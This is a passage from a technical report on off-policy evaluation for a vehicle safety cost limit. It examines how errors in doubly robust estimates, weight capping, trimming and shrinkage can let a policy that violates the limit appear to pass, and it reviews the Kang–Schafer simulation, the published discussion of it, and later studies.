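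Regularisation can cause both errors at once. It pulls the predicted cost of a rare event down towards zero, so the model underpredicts, and it pulls the estimated probability of a rare action up towards a more common value, so the weight is too small. This combination hides a violation. Truncation also makes weights too small, by design.

The next table gives the average estimate for three predicted costs and three weights. The true cost is 5, the true weight is 50, the true expected cost is 0.05, and the limit is 0.03.

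| Predicted cost of going fast in a hazard | Weight 20 | Weight 50 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 (false pass) | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.068 | 0.05 | 0.02 (false pass) |

With a prediction of 1 and a weight of 100, the estimate is 0.09, almost twice the true cost. The candidate correctly fails at the limit of 0.03, but if the limit were 0.06, the same estimate would lead to rejecting a policy that meets the limit.

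The bottom row concerns a pessimistic cost model, which predicts 8 instead of 5. Without a correction, the estimate would be 0.08, and the candidate would fail. With a weight of 100, the correction term subtracts 0.0002 × 100 × 3 = 0.06, twice what it should, and the estimate drops to 0.02. With a weight of 150, it would drop to −0.01. Training a cost model to overestimate cost therefore protects against false passes only if nobody adds a correction with weights that are too large.

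### Errors that cancel until the correction separates them

The formula averages products, so two parts that are each right on average can still produce an error. Suppose half of all hazards occur on ice and the rest on dry roads. Going fast has a cost of 10 in 90% of cases on ice and 10% of cases on a dry road, so its average cost is 9 on ice and 1 on a dry road. The average over all hazards is still 5.

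The cost model predicts 5 on both ice and dry roads, which is 4 too low on ice and 4 too high on dry roads. These errors cancel, so the model's estimate is exactly right at 0.05. The true weight is 50 in both cases, but the modeller uses 20 on ice and 80 on dry roads, which average 50 over the logged fast hazards.

The correction term should average zero. Instead, it gives too little weight to the records that cost more than the model predicts and too much to those that cost less. The error is

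$$0.005 \times (0.4-1) \times 4 \;+\; 0.005 \times (1.6-1) \times (-4) = -0.024,$$

so the estimate is 0.026 and the candidate gets a false pass. Without the correction, the same cost model would have given the right verdict. Checking that the model is right on average and that the weights are right on average would not reveal the problem, because it comes from the way the two sets of errors vary together.

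### Many-step problems

In a task with $T$ steps, a cost value function replaces the cost model. It predicts $\hat Q_t(x,a)$, the total cost from step $t$ to the end of the episode if the vehicle takes action $a$ in situation $x$ and then follows the candidate policy. Let $\hat V_t(x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\hat Q_t(x,a)$ be the average prediction over the candidate policy's actions, with $\hat V_{T+1} = 0$.

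The one-step residual compares this prediction with the cost of the current step plus the predicted cost of the rest:

$$\delta_t(x,a) = q_t(x,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x, a_t = a\big] - \hat Q_t(x,a).$$

A positive residual means that the function underpredicts relative to its own prediction one step later.

The weights can be state-action density ratios. Let $p^\pi_t(x,a)$ be the probability that an episode under the candidate policy is in situation $x$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and $p^\mu_t(x,a)$ the same probability under the logging policy. The true weight is $w_t = p^\pi_t / p^\mu_t$. The doubly robust estimate averages the following quantity over the logged episodes:

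$$\hat V_1(x_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat w_t(x_t,a_t)\big(c_t + \hat V_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) - \hat Q_t(x_t,a_t)\big).$$

To find its error, first add up the residuals along an episode under the candidate policy. The average of $\hat Q_t(x_t,a_t)$ there is the average of $\hat V_t(x_t)$, so each predicted future cost appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the actual costs and the first prediction, which gives

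$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_1(x_1)\big] + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{p^\pi_t}\big[\delta_t\big].$$

In the logged data, the estimate weights each residual by $\hat w_t$ instead of $w_t$. The difference is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J_{\text{DR}}] - J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{p^\pi_t}\Big[\Big(\frac{\hat w_t}{w_t}-1\Big)\,\delta_t\Big].$$

With one step, this is the earlier formula. Over $T$ steps, the errors add up to at most $T\varepsilon\eta$ if no residual exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size and no weight has a relative error above $\eta$. The total can reach this bound if the errors all have the same sign.

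An error in a weight matters only where the residual is nonzero. Suppose a drive is certain to end in a collision with a cost of 5, and the cost value function predicts 0 until the last second and 5 from then on. Each earlier prediction is 5 too low, but almost all the residuals are zero because each prediction matches the next. The only positive residual is at the step where the prediction jumps from 0 to 5, so an error in the weight matters only at that step. The near-zero predictions in Gelo and colleagues' highway data are a similar failure.

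Errors grow faster when the weight for a step is the product of the action-probability ratios up to that step, as in Jiang and Li's version. The same formula applies, but the relative errors in the ratios multiply. Suppose the faulty model's shortfall of 0.04 is spread evenly over 20 steps and every ratio is 10% too small. The weight is 0.9 of its true value at the first step and 0.12 at the twentieth. The correction recovers about 40% of the shortfall, and the estimate is about 0.026. An error of 10% per step therefore reduces the correction about as much as the 60% error did in the single decision. If every ratio were 10% too large instead, the estimate would be about 0.136, almost three times the true cost.

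Density ratios avoid this multiplication and make better use of limited overlap. If the candidate's first action never occurs in the log, a product of ratios cannot represent any later step of the candidate's episodes, but a density ratio can still use logged records from the same later situations if the logging policy reached them by another route. Density ratios are harder to obtain, however, because they depend on how often each policy reaches a situation as well as on what it does there.

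### Kang and Schafer's simulation

The formula shows that two errors can combine badly, but not whether they do when both models look reasonable. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) tests this with a simulation.

The simulated population has an outcome $y$ with a mean of 210 and a standard deviation of about 36. About half of the people do not report their outcome, and the task is to estimate the average for everyone. In this report's terms, the two actions are reporting and not reporting. The logging policy reports with a probability that varies from person to person, and the candidate policy always reports. The importance weight is 1 divided by the person's reporting probability, and a regression that predicts $y$ serves as the cost model.

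Four independent, normally distributed variables determine both the outcome and the reporting probability:

$$y = 210 + 27.4z_1 + 13.7(z_2+z_3+z_4) + \varepsilon,$$

$$P(\text{report}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,z_1 - 0.5z_2 + 0.25z_3 + 0.1z_4}}.$$

People with a high $z_1$ tend to have high outcomes and tend not to report them. The average outcome is 200 among those who report and 220 among those who don't.

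The analyst sees only transformed versions of the four variables, such as $e^{z_1/2}$ and $(z_2+z_4+20)^2$. The analyst uses these to fit a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for reporting. Both models would be correct with the original variables but are wrong with the transformed ones. Still, on the scale on which each model is linear, its predictions have a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model. In one sample of 200, the linear regression explained 81% of the variation in reported outcomes, and the usual diagnostic checks gave little reason to doubt either model.

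Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 samples of each size. The table shows their results for samples of 1,000 people. Root mean squared error gives large errors extra influence, while half of the samples have errors no larger than the median absolute error.

| Estimate | Bias | Root mean squared error | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression alone, wrong | −0.84 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Weighted average, wrong weights | 5.05 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
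| Doubly robust, both right | 0.00 | 1.17 | 0.79 |
| Doubly robust, only the regression wrong | 0.06 | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| Doubly robust, only the weights wrong | −0.02 | 1.49 | 0.80 |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | −21.03 | 157.21 | 5.32 |

When one of the two models was right, the doubly robust estimate had almost no bias, as the theory predicts. When both were wrong, its bias was as much as 25 times that of the regression alone, and it did worse in larger samples. With 200 people, the doubly robust estimate had a bias of −5.12 and a root mean squared error of 12.96, compared with −0.57 and 3.26 for the regression alone.

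Kang and Schafer also tried other ways of combining the two models, but none did as well as the regression alone when both models were wrong. Fitting the regression with the weights gave a bias of −2.99 in the larger samples. The best method sorted people into five groups by estimated reporting probability and added the groups to the regression, which gave a bias of −1.49. Adding the inverse of the estimated probability as a predictor gave a bias of −7,527.

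The bias was −21.03 because some estimates were extremely low. If the outcome were a cost with a limit of 200, the average estimate of 189 would pass, although the true average of 210 is over the limit. But half of the samples had an error of 5.32 or less, so at least half would still have given the right verdict. A negative average error therefore doesn't mean that most logs give a false pass, and an average error close to zero wouldn't guarantee the right verdict from a single log.

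### The published discussion

Several statisticians replied in the same journal issue. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, reran the simulation. With both models wrong and 1,000 people per sample, they found a bias of −13.91 for the doubly robust estimate. Tan's rerun gave a bias of −26 and a root mean squared error of 308. The average errors differ so much because they depend on a few extreme samples. The median absolute error is more stable. It was 5.32 in the original simulation and 5.56 in Tan's rerun, compared with 1.15 in both for the regression estimate.

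Robins and colleagues traced the extremes to individual people. In one sample, the estimate was −2,213 because of a single person whose weight should have been 38.7 but was 17,068, more than 400 times too large. The regression alone gave 205.78 in that sample. For one person to pull the estimate so low, the regression must have overpredicted that person's outcome by roughly 140. A prediction that is too high and a weight that is too large are the combination in the bottom right corner of the hazard table.

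Robins and colleagues attribute the larger bias and variance at 1,000 people to this sample and one other. Removing the two samples cut the variance from 6,854 to 890 but removed much less of the bias. Their estimates, −2,213 and −175, account for only 2.8 of the 13.91 points of bias, so the remaining samples still average about 11 too low, more than twice the bias of −4.90 that Robins and colleagues found for samples of 200.

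Their main objection was that Kang and Schafer's population suited the regression, which they suggested was due to either "unusual luck" or "cherry-picking". To show this, they kept the population and both models but reversed who reports, so the analyst saw only the outcomes that had been missing before. With both models wrong and 1,000 people, the regression alone now had a bias of 4.97 and a root mean squared error of about 5.2. For the standard doubly robust estimate, these were 3.07 and about 3.4. All the doubly robust estimates they tried beat the regression, though each still had a bias of at least 2.6. The plain weighted estimate had the smallest bias, at 0.39.

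They also pointed out that Robins and Wang had earlier warned against doubly robust estimates when weights vary greatly. In such cases, they recommend either not estimating the average or reporting how much the estimate changes across models.

Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, point out that when some reporting probabilities are small, a regression has to extrapolate to people unlike those who reported. The extrapolation went well in Kang and Schafer's population, where the weights failed badly, but one could equally build a population where the extrapolation fails. Tsiatis and Davidian therefore doubt that simulations can settle which method is better in general.

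They suggest a hybrid estimate that would be hazardous for a cost limit. It uses the regression's prediction wherever the estimated probability is below a small threshold, and the doubly robust estimate elsewhere. In the hazard example, the true logging probability of going fast is 0.02. With a threshold of 0.03, the hybrid would use the faulty prediction of 1 for the case in which the cost arises. It would then estimate 0.01, a false pass, even with perfectly known logging probabilities. They also suggest pulling estimated probabilities towards a common value, which would have the same effect as the pseudo-records above. Both methods stabilise an estimate, which for many purposes is worth some bias, but both are dangerous when the cost appears in the rare records.

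Tan agreed that two wrong models need not be better than one, but added that they need not be worse either. In one of the transformed variables, he replaced $(z_2+z_4+20)^2$ with $(z_3+z_4+20)^2$. This made the wrong regression look even better, as its predictions now had a correlation of 0.99 with the correct ones. Yet with 1,000 people, its bias was 2.2 and its root mean squared error was 2.67. A doubly robust estimate that Tan designed had a bias of 0.61 and a root mean squared error of 1.46, while the standard doubly robust estimate still had a very large bias of −31. His results therefore support some doubly robust methods, but not the simple correction term when the weights are extreme.

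Tan also pointed out that the reporting model is easier to check than the outcome model. The analyst knows who reported, so they can test a model of reporting on everyone, but they can test an outcome model only on people who reported. The usual checks cannot detect an outcome model's errors where hardly anyone reported. The same applies to a cost model. Every logged hazard helps show how often the logging policy goes fast, but only the two or so hazards where it went fast help show what going fast costs.

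In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) denied having chosen a case that favoured regression. They had modelled the simulation on a real study of dieting and body mass among adolescents, and had expected it to show the benefits of using two models. They also explained why the regression did so well. Its predictions were too low in the middle of the range and too high at the extremes. Among people who did not report, these errors nearly cancelled, leaving an average shortfall of 1.68. Half the population did not report, so the overall bias was −0.84. As in the example with ice, a model with large local errors gave a good average, and the correction made the errors cancel less fully.

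In the reversed simulation, the errors no longer cancelled because the regression overpredicted throughout the missing group. Kang and Schafer found that plotting the regression's errors against the estimated reporting probability made the problem obvious. Adding a flexible function of that probability to the regression reduced its bias from 4.97 to 2.40, and its root mean squared error was lower than that of any doubly robust estimate in Robins and colleagues' rerun. A similar repair in Tan's version reduced the bias to 0.30. Kang and Schafer concluded that either approach can work with care, and that either can fail if a simulation prevents the analyst from responding to visible warnings.

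The exchange is good evidence that mild errors in both models can make the standard doubly robust estimate much worse than a model alone. That doesn't mean a safety check should rely on the cost model alone. Kang and Schafer's regression was fitted to hundreds of reported outcomes, and its errors went in both directions. A cost model that shrinks a rare cost towards zero errs in one direction, so its errors don't cancel. The rejoinder's repair would also be hard to apply to the vehicle, because a plot of errors for fast hazards would contain about two points.

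### What "two chances" means

Bang and Robins recommended doubly robust estimates for routine use in 2005. They argued that the bias will be small if either model is nearly correct, which gives the analyst "two chances to get nearly correct inferences" (quoted in Kang and Schafer).

The product formula supports this claim when the weights are nearly correct. If every weight is within 10% of its true value, the error is at most 10% of the model's average absolute error under the candidate policy. In the hazard example, that is 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004, so the estimate is at least 0.046 and the candidate fails. However, a small error in the logging probability can still make the weight very wrong. Estimating that probability as 0.05 when it is really 0.02 is an error of only three percentage points, but it removes 60% of the correction.

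A nearly correct model gives less protection. Suppose it predicts 5.1 instead of 5. With weights 400 times too large, as for the one person in the simulation, the error would be 0.01 × 399 × (−0.1), or about −0.4, which is eight times the true cost in magnitude. The bias is small only if the model is close to the truth and the weights are not far off.

The two chances are also not independent, because the same missing information can spoil both models. Kang and Schafer's analyst gets both regressions wrong because they see only transformed versions of the same four variables. Those transformed variables still contain enough information to explain who reports, an advantage that many users of logs lack. Doubly robust methods assume that this information is available, which Kang and Schafer consider unrealistic in many applications.

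The vehicle example shows what can happen when the log omits something the driver could see. Suppose a human driver produced the log and could see ice, but the log does not record it. The driver never goes fast on ice and goes fast in 4% of hazards on dry roads, so the overall rate is still 2%. Every logged fast hazard was on a dry road and cost 1 on average. An analyst who fits the cost model and the logging probability perfectly to the recorded variables gets a prediction of 1 and a weight of 50. Recorded and predicted costs agree on average, so the correction term averages zero and the estimate is 0.01. But the candidate also goes fast on ice, so its true cost is 0.05.

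The product formula shows where this error arises once ice is treated as part of the situation. On dry roads the true weight is 25, so the weight of 50 is twice too large, but the predicted cost is right and no error results. On ice the log has no fast records, so the cost model's full error remains, 0.005 × (9 − 1) = 0.04. Fitting either model better to the recorded variables would not reduce it.

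## What does truncating the weights do to the correction?

Even when analysts know the logging probabilities exactly, they often lower the largest weights below their correct values, because a few records with large weights can make an estimate extremely noisy. In the hazard example, a log of 10,000 episodes contains one costly fast hazard on average. Its cost exceeds the prediction by 9 and its weight is 50, so it adds 9 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.045, one and a half times the cost limit, to the doubly robust estimate. The estimate is about 0.01 if the log has no such record and about 0.1 if it has two. Its standard deviation is about 0.045, nearly as large as the true cost of 0.05.

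Lower weights reduce this noise, but they also remove part of the correction, so part of the cost model's error comes back.

### Four ways to limit a weight

Truncation, or capping, replaces every weight above a maximum $M$ with $M$. Trimming drops records with extreme weights. Shrinkage lowers all weights by a smooth formula that reduces the largest weights most. Switching uses the cost model's prediction alone for any action whose weight is above a threshold, and the logged costs for the rest.

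Su, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CAB*, place capping, switching and the doubly robust estimate in one family of estimators that differ only in how they weight predicted and recorded costs. They point out that switching makes the estimate jump when a small change in the candidate policy moves an action's weight across the threshold $M$. Their own method instead blends the two costs when an action's weight $w$ is above $M$, giving the recorded cost a share $M/w$ and the prediction the rest.

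The table shows each method applied to the hazard example, where the only weight above 1 is 50. The shrinkage formula is $\lambda w/(w^2+\lambda)$, with $\lambda = 100$.

| Method | Weight used for a fast hazard | Average doubly robust estimate | Verdict at a limit of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 0.05 | Fails, correctly |
| Capping at 10 | 10 | 0.018 | False pass |
| Shrinkage | 1.9 | 0.012 | False pass |
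| Trimming weights above 10 | 0 | 0.01 | False pass |
| Switching above 10 | None, prediction only | 0.01 | False pass |

Under the shrinkage formula, the adjusted weight rises with the original weight only up to $w = \sqrt{\lambda}$, then falls. With $\lambda = 100$, a record with a weight of 10 gets an adjusted weight of 5, while a fast hazard with a weight of 50 gets only 1.9. The rarest actions therefore contribute less to the correction than moderately rare ones.

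Some caps are hard to notice. Code may replace any logging probability below 0.05 with 0.05, perhaps to avoid dividing by a tiny number. This caps the weight at 20 for an action that the candidate always takes. In the example, that leads to the same false pass as wrongly estimating the logging probability at 5%.

### Which way a cap moves the estimate

For the plain weighted average of costs, the direction is certain. A capped weight is never larger than the original, and costs are never negative, so

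$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(w,M)\,c\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[w\,c] = J(\pi).$$

Capping the weights can only lower the expected value of the estimate, which is cautious when the constraint sets a minimum reward but dangerous when it sets a maximum cost. In the hazard example, the average with weights capped at $M$ is 0.0002 × $M$ × 5. A cap of 10 therefore gives 0.01, and any cap up to 30 makes the violated constraint look satisfied.

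The caution depends on the rewards being non-negative. If a program records a cost of 10 as a reward of −10, capping the weights makes the average reward less negative, so the policy looks better than it is.

The doubly robust estimate caps the weights on recorded cost minus predicted cost, which can have either sign. If $s = \min(1, M/w)$ is the share of each weight that remains, the general error formula gives

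$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J_{\text{capped}}] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\big(s\,q(x,a) + (1-s)\,\hat q(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

On average, the capped estimate mixes the true cost with the model's prediction. The blending method gives the same average when the weights are exact. The prediction's share grows with the weight, so the estimate relies most on the model where the log contains the least evidence about whether the model is right.

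For a fast hazard and a cap of 10, $s$ is 0.2, so the mixture is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 and the estimate is 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018. As with a mistaken weight, any cap below 25 lets the violating policy pass on average.

More data does not help if the cap stays the same. With 10,000 episodes and a cap of 10, the candidate fails only if the log contains three or more costly fast hazards, as about 8% of logs do. With 100,000 episodes, the candidate fails in fewer than one log in a thousand, because the estimate varies less around 0.018.

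If the model overpredicts cost, capping the weights leaves the estimate too high, which is the safer error. With a prediction of 8 and a cap of 10, the average estimate is 0.01 × (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 8) = 0.074. Capping also protects against weights that are far too large, such as the weight of 17,068 in Robins and colleagues' simulation. Capping is therefore most justified when the weights are unreliable and the model overpredicts, and least justified when the weights are exact and the model underpredicts.

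In many-step problems, a cap can take effect even when the two policies differ only moderately at each step. If the candidate is twice as likely as the logging policy to take each of ten actions in a row, the weight for the tenth step is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A cap of 100 then removes about 90% of the correction at that step.

### Why caps chosen for accuracy ignore the direction of the error

The usual way to choose a cap is to minimise mean squared error, which is the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias. Squaring removes the sign, so an estimate 0.02 below the true cost counts the same as one 0.02 above it.

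Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2020), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, show that both capping and the smooth formula follow from this criterion. They work with rewards between 0 and 1 and look for a new weight $v$ between 0 and $w$. If nothing is known about the reward model's quality, the bias is at most the average of $w - v$, and the variance depends on the average of $v^2$. For each record, they therefore minimise

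$$2\lambda(w - v) + v^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much bias matters relative to variance. The derivative is zero at $v = \lambda$, so the best weight is $\min(\lambda, w)$, which is a cap. A second bound takes the model's accuracy into account and leads to minimising $\lambda(w-v)^2 + w^2v^2$, whose solution is the shrinkage formula in the table.

Su and colleagues call the first method "pessimistic" shrinkage and the second "optimistic". These names describe the assumption about the model's accuracy, not the direction of the error, so a pessimistic cap can still make a dangerous policy look safe. They define bias as an absolute value, which is reasonable for their purpose of estimating average reward accurately.

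The hazard example shows how badly the criterion can fit a safety check. The figures are for a log of 10,000 episodes.

| Estimate | Average | Root mean squared error | Average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost model alone | 0.010 | 0.040 | False pass |
| Doubly robust, cap of 10 | 0.018 | 0.033 | False pass |
| Doubly robust, cap of 22 | 0.028 | 0.030 | False pass |
| Doubly robust, no cap | 0.050 | 0.045 | Fails, correctly |

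Capping the weights at about 22 gives the lowest error, but the resulting estimate makes the violating policy appear to satisfy the constraint. Even the faulty cost model, which misses 80% of the cost, has a lower error than the only unbiased estimate.

The best cap rises with the size of the log because a larger log reduces variance but not bias. The best cap exceeds 25 once the log has about 13,000 episodes. With 100,000 episodes it is about 44, which gives an average estimate of 0.045 and the right verdict. These calculations use the true costs, but an analyst has to estimate the bias from the log. About 37% of logs with 10,000 episodes contain no costly fast hazard, so nothing in them indicates that the cap hides any cost.

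### How trimming removes double robustness

*Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) shows that trimming leaves the doubly robust estimate with only one of its two protections. Trimming does no harm if the outcome model is right, because the dropped terms average zero. But if only the weights are right, the estimate needs the correction term everywhere the outcome model is wrong, including in the records that trimming removes.

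The test used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an outcome in a treated group with the change in a comparison group. Comparison units that closely resemble treated ones get large weights. For example, a unit whose characteristics imply a 95% chance of treatment has a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19 before scaling. Trimming at a threshold $h$ drops comparison units whose chance of being in the comparison group is below $h$.

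Ma and colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets of 10,000 units each, with a true effect of zero. Between 5% and 10% of comparison units had an estimated chance of treatment above 95%. They measured coverage, the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true effect. When the outcome model was correct and the weights were wrong, coverage stayed near 95% at every positive truncation threshold. When the weights were correct and the outcome model was wrong, coverage fell to 71% at a threshold of 0.05 and 34% at 0.10.

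These intervals fail because trimming shifts their centre, and a larger sample at the same threshold would shrink them around the wrong value. The problem is more extreme for the vehicle. The logging policy goes fast in 2% of hazards, so a threshold of 0.05 drops every fast hazard, and the estimate is 0.01 whatever the cost of those hazards.

### A correction for trimmed records

Ma and colleagues propose to keep the trimming but estimate what the dropped records would have contributed. For a candidate that always takes the same action in a given situation, let $A$ be the probability of that action under the logging policy. Let $B$ be the recorded cost minus the predicted cost if the log contains that action, and 0 otherwise. The correction term is the average of $B/A$, which becomes unstable when $A$ is close to zero.

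Now let $\xi(a)$ be the average of $B$ over situations where the logging probability is $a$. The logging policy takes the action in a share $a$ of these situations, so if the weights are right,

$$\xi(a) = a\,g(a),$$

where $g(a)$ is the cost model's average shortfall there. As $a$ approaches zero, so does $\xi(a)$, but $\xi(a)/a$ approaches $g(0)$, which is the slope of $\xi$ at zero. The simplest version of the method estimates this slope and uses it for all the dropped situations:

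$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,A_i \ge h}\frac{B_i}{A_i} \;+\; \hat P(A<h)\,\hat\xi'(0).$$

The first part is the trimmed correction term, and $\hat P(A<h)$ is the share of situations where $A$ is below the threshold $h$. Ma and colleagues get the slope by fitting a cubic polynomial to $B$ as a function of $A$. They also scale the weights so that they average one, and apply the same repair to the scaling factor. They recommend a threshold of 0.05 and advise against higher-order versions, which did worse in finite samples.

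If the outcome model is right instead, $\xi$ is zero everywhere, so there is nothing to repair. The method therefore still protects against an error in either model alone. In the simulations, its coverage was 94–95% whichever model was wrong, and at a threshold of 0.05 its intervals were narrower than those without trimming.

The method assumes that the cost model's shortfall changes smoothly as actions become rarer, so that better-covered situations are informative about the rarest ones. A careful logging policy can break this assumption. Suppose a driver sometimes goes fast in mild hazards, where the shortfall is 1, and almost never in severe ones, where it is 4. If the few severe records hardly influence the polynomial, the estimated slope will be close to 1. If severe hazards make up 1% of episodes, the repair then adds about 0.01, but the missing cost is 0.04.

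The original hazard example gives the method even less information. The logging probability takes only one value below the threshold, 0.02, and there are no other hazards with slightly higher probabilities to learn from, so a cubic curve cannot be estimated.

At least one of the two models must also be right, and Ma and colleagues confirm that every version they tested is inconsistent when both are wrong. Their theory also places conditions on the threshold for the recommended first-order version: as the sample size $n$ grows, $nh^2$ must stay bounded and $nh^4$ must grow without limit. As stated, these conditions cannot both hold, so support for the recommended version comes mainly from the simulations.

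One of their applications, which resembles the vehicle's log, used survey data on American households to estimate how participating in 401(k) retirement plans affects savings. The untrimmed estimate was a loss of $13,042 with a standard error of $16,223, because two households had weights of about 31 and 98. The corrected estimate was a gain of $8,864 with a standard error of $2,471, in line with earlier studies. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to trimming, since the repair has little to reconstruct when so few records are involved.

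The savings study has evidence from thousands of households, so it makes sense to distrust a result that depends on two of them. But in the vehicle's log, the two fast hazards are the only evidence of what the candidate would do in a hazard.

Ma and colleagues suggest plotting the estimate against the threshold. In their applications, the estimate jumps when trimming starts and then stays stable, which they take as a sign that the repair works. But plain trimming would produce a similar plot for the vehicle, where the estimate would be 0.05 at thresholds below 0.02 and stay at 0.01 above that. Stability is therefore weak evidence that the repair works if the dropped records are all of one kind.

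### Why trimming helped in another simulation

In *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, Yang, Thomas and Li (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about trimming. They simulated studies of 500 people with six characteristics, in which a treatment raised everyone's outcome by 1. In the setting below, about 40% of people received the treatment and overlap was poor, with 36% of people having a chance of treatment below 0.05 or above 0.95. A wrong model used the square of one characteristic instead of the characteristic itself. The results are from 10,000 simulated studies, with bias in brackets.

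| Wrong model | Root mean squared error, no trimming | Root mean squared error, trimming at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.47 (0.00) | 0.16 (0.00) |
| Weights only | 0.24 (0.00) | 0.16 (0.00) |
| Outcome only | 2.11 (−0.07) | 0.19 (−0.02) |
| Both | 1.07 (−0.98) | 0.86 (−0.84) |

When only the outcome model was wrong, trimming reduced the error by about 90% and added no bias. Ma and colleagues found that trimming ruined coverage in this same case.

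The constant treatment effect explains part of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues describe trimming as a shift to a population with adequate overlap, so it removes people with extreme probabilities from both the estimate and the population the estimate describes. Since the treatment adds 1 for everyone, the average effect among the remaining people is the same as in the full population. If the effect were 1 for people in the middle and 3 for the 36% at the extremes, the full average would be 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 3 = 1.72. Trimming would still give about 1, an error of about −0.72.

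But a constant effect isn't enough for trimming to work. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, the average effect was also the same for everyone (zero), but they dropped only comparison units and kept all the treated units that resembled them. The estimate for those treated units then had to rely on the wrong outcome model. Yang and colleagues' favourable result therefore needs both a constant effect and the removal of the same kinds of people from both groups.

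When both models were wrong, trimming helped little because nearly all of the error was bias, mostly from people with moderate probabilities, whom trimming keeps. The constant effect does not explain this result. When both models instead left out two characteristics, trimming reduced the error only from 1.05 to 1.00. Trimming helped more when only 10% of people received the treatment. In that setting, with the squared characteristic in both models, it reduced the error from 1.48 to 0.47, although a bias of −0.38 remained.

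The untrimmed estimate had a smaller error when both models were wrong (1.07) than when only the outcome model was wrong (2.11). Yang and colleagues explain that a wrong treatment model can produce less extreme weights than the correct one. It can therefore act like an unintended cap on the weights, reducing noise but adding bias.

Trimming is still unsuitable for a cost limit, because the limit applies to the average cost over all situations, and costs vary widely between them. Removing every situation in which the logging policy goes fast less than 5% of the time would remove all the hazards. The estimated cost of the remaining episodes would be exactly zero, which is correct for driving without hazards but irrelevant to the limit.

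Yang and colleagues' medical example suggests that effects can vary with overlap. They compared two operations for uterine fibroids in 1,060 patients, using a quality-of-life score. The estimated difference was 4.95 points with trimming at 0.05 and 3.73 with trimming at 0.10. They see this drop as a possible sign that the effect differs between groups of patients, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that it could also be noise.

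### A benchmark in which capping rarely helped

Capping often makes little difference when weights are already moderate. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested estimates of policies that treat a fixed share of people, such as the 20% of customers most likely to respond to an offer. These policies choose whom to treat without randomness, so weights become large wherever the logging policy rarely took the same action.

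Li compared the plain weighted average with versions that capped the weights at 5, 10 and 50, using simulated outcomes so that the true values were known. The logging policy was similar to the candidate, different from it, or unrelated to it. In all three settings, the median change in error was zero for every cap, and a cap of 10 helped in at most a quarter of the test conditions. With a similar logging policy, a cap of 5 made the worst errors slightly larger.

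Capping failed mainly because every logging probability was at least 0.02, so no weight could exceed 50. When Li lowered this floor to 0.005, which allows weights up to 200, capping reduced the median error of the weighted average from 11.1% to 9.0% of the true value. The doubly robust estimate had a median error of about 4% without any cap. Li attributes the failure of capping to bounded weights, not to allocation problems in general.

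The older alternatives made little difference either. Switching gave the same estimate as the plain doubly robust method in 96.6% of conditions, because the automatically chosen threshold was usually above the largest weight. Shrinkage reduced the median error by less than 0.1 percentage points. Unknown logging probabilities mattered far more. When Li estimated them from the data, the share of conditions in which the weighted average was off by more than 10% rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%. The doubly robust estimate hardly changed, because its outcome model was accurate enough to compensate for the errors in the weights.

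This is a preprint by a single researcher, and its results provide little evidence about rare costs. Li's error measures don't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, and the capping tests used continuous outcomes, so every record carried some information about the average. In the hazard example, which has a weight of 50, within the benchmark's bounds, a cap of 10 reduces the root mean squared error but turns a correct verdict into a false pass.

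### What to use instead of a cap

The current alternatives either estimate a different quantity or need information that the vehicle's log does not have. When overlap is poor, Yang and colleagues recommend overlap weighting, which weights each person by the probability of the option they did not receive. Each situation then counts in proportion to the product of the two options' probabilities. A situation with an even split gets a weight of 0.25, while a hazard in which the logging policy goes fast 2% of the time gets 0.0196. As with trimming, the estimate then mostly concerns situations that the log covers well.

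For analysts who cannot change the target population, Yang and colleagues suggest balancing weights, which make the weighted log match the target population's characteristics while keeping the weights as even as possible. They can prevent the extreme weights that a poor model of the logging policy produces. But if fast hazards must make up 1% of 10,000 weighted episodes and the log contains only two of them, each still needs a weight of 50. Yang and colleagues also suggest flexible outcome models, but these would have only two fast-hazard episodes to learn from.

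Ma and colleagues' repair keeps the original target. It is the strongest of these options if logging probabilities vary smoothly and rare actions resemble somewhat less rare ones. An analyst would need to justify that resemblance with knowledge from outside the log.

The direction of the error is easier to control than the noise. An analyst could cap only the weights of records that cost less than predicted. If the weights are exact, the estimate can then be too high on average but not too low. In the hazard example, a cap of 10 on those records would give an average estimate of 0.01 + 0.0001 × 50 × 9 − 0.0001 × 10 × 1 = 0.054. Adding a worst-case cost for the weight that a cap removes also pushes the estimate upwards. But the one-sided cap would leave the standard deviation at about 0.045, because nearly all the noise comes from the costly records, which are also the only evidence that the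 candidate is unsafe.

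## Do untruncated weights and confidence bounds catch the violation?

With exact, uncapped weights, the doubly robust estimate in the hazard example averages 0.05, the true cost, over many logs. But an organisation has only one log, and in most logs of moderate size the estimate is far below 0.05.

### Right on average, wrong in most logs

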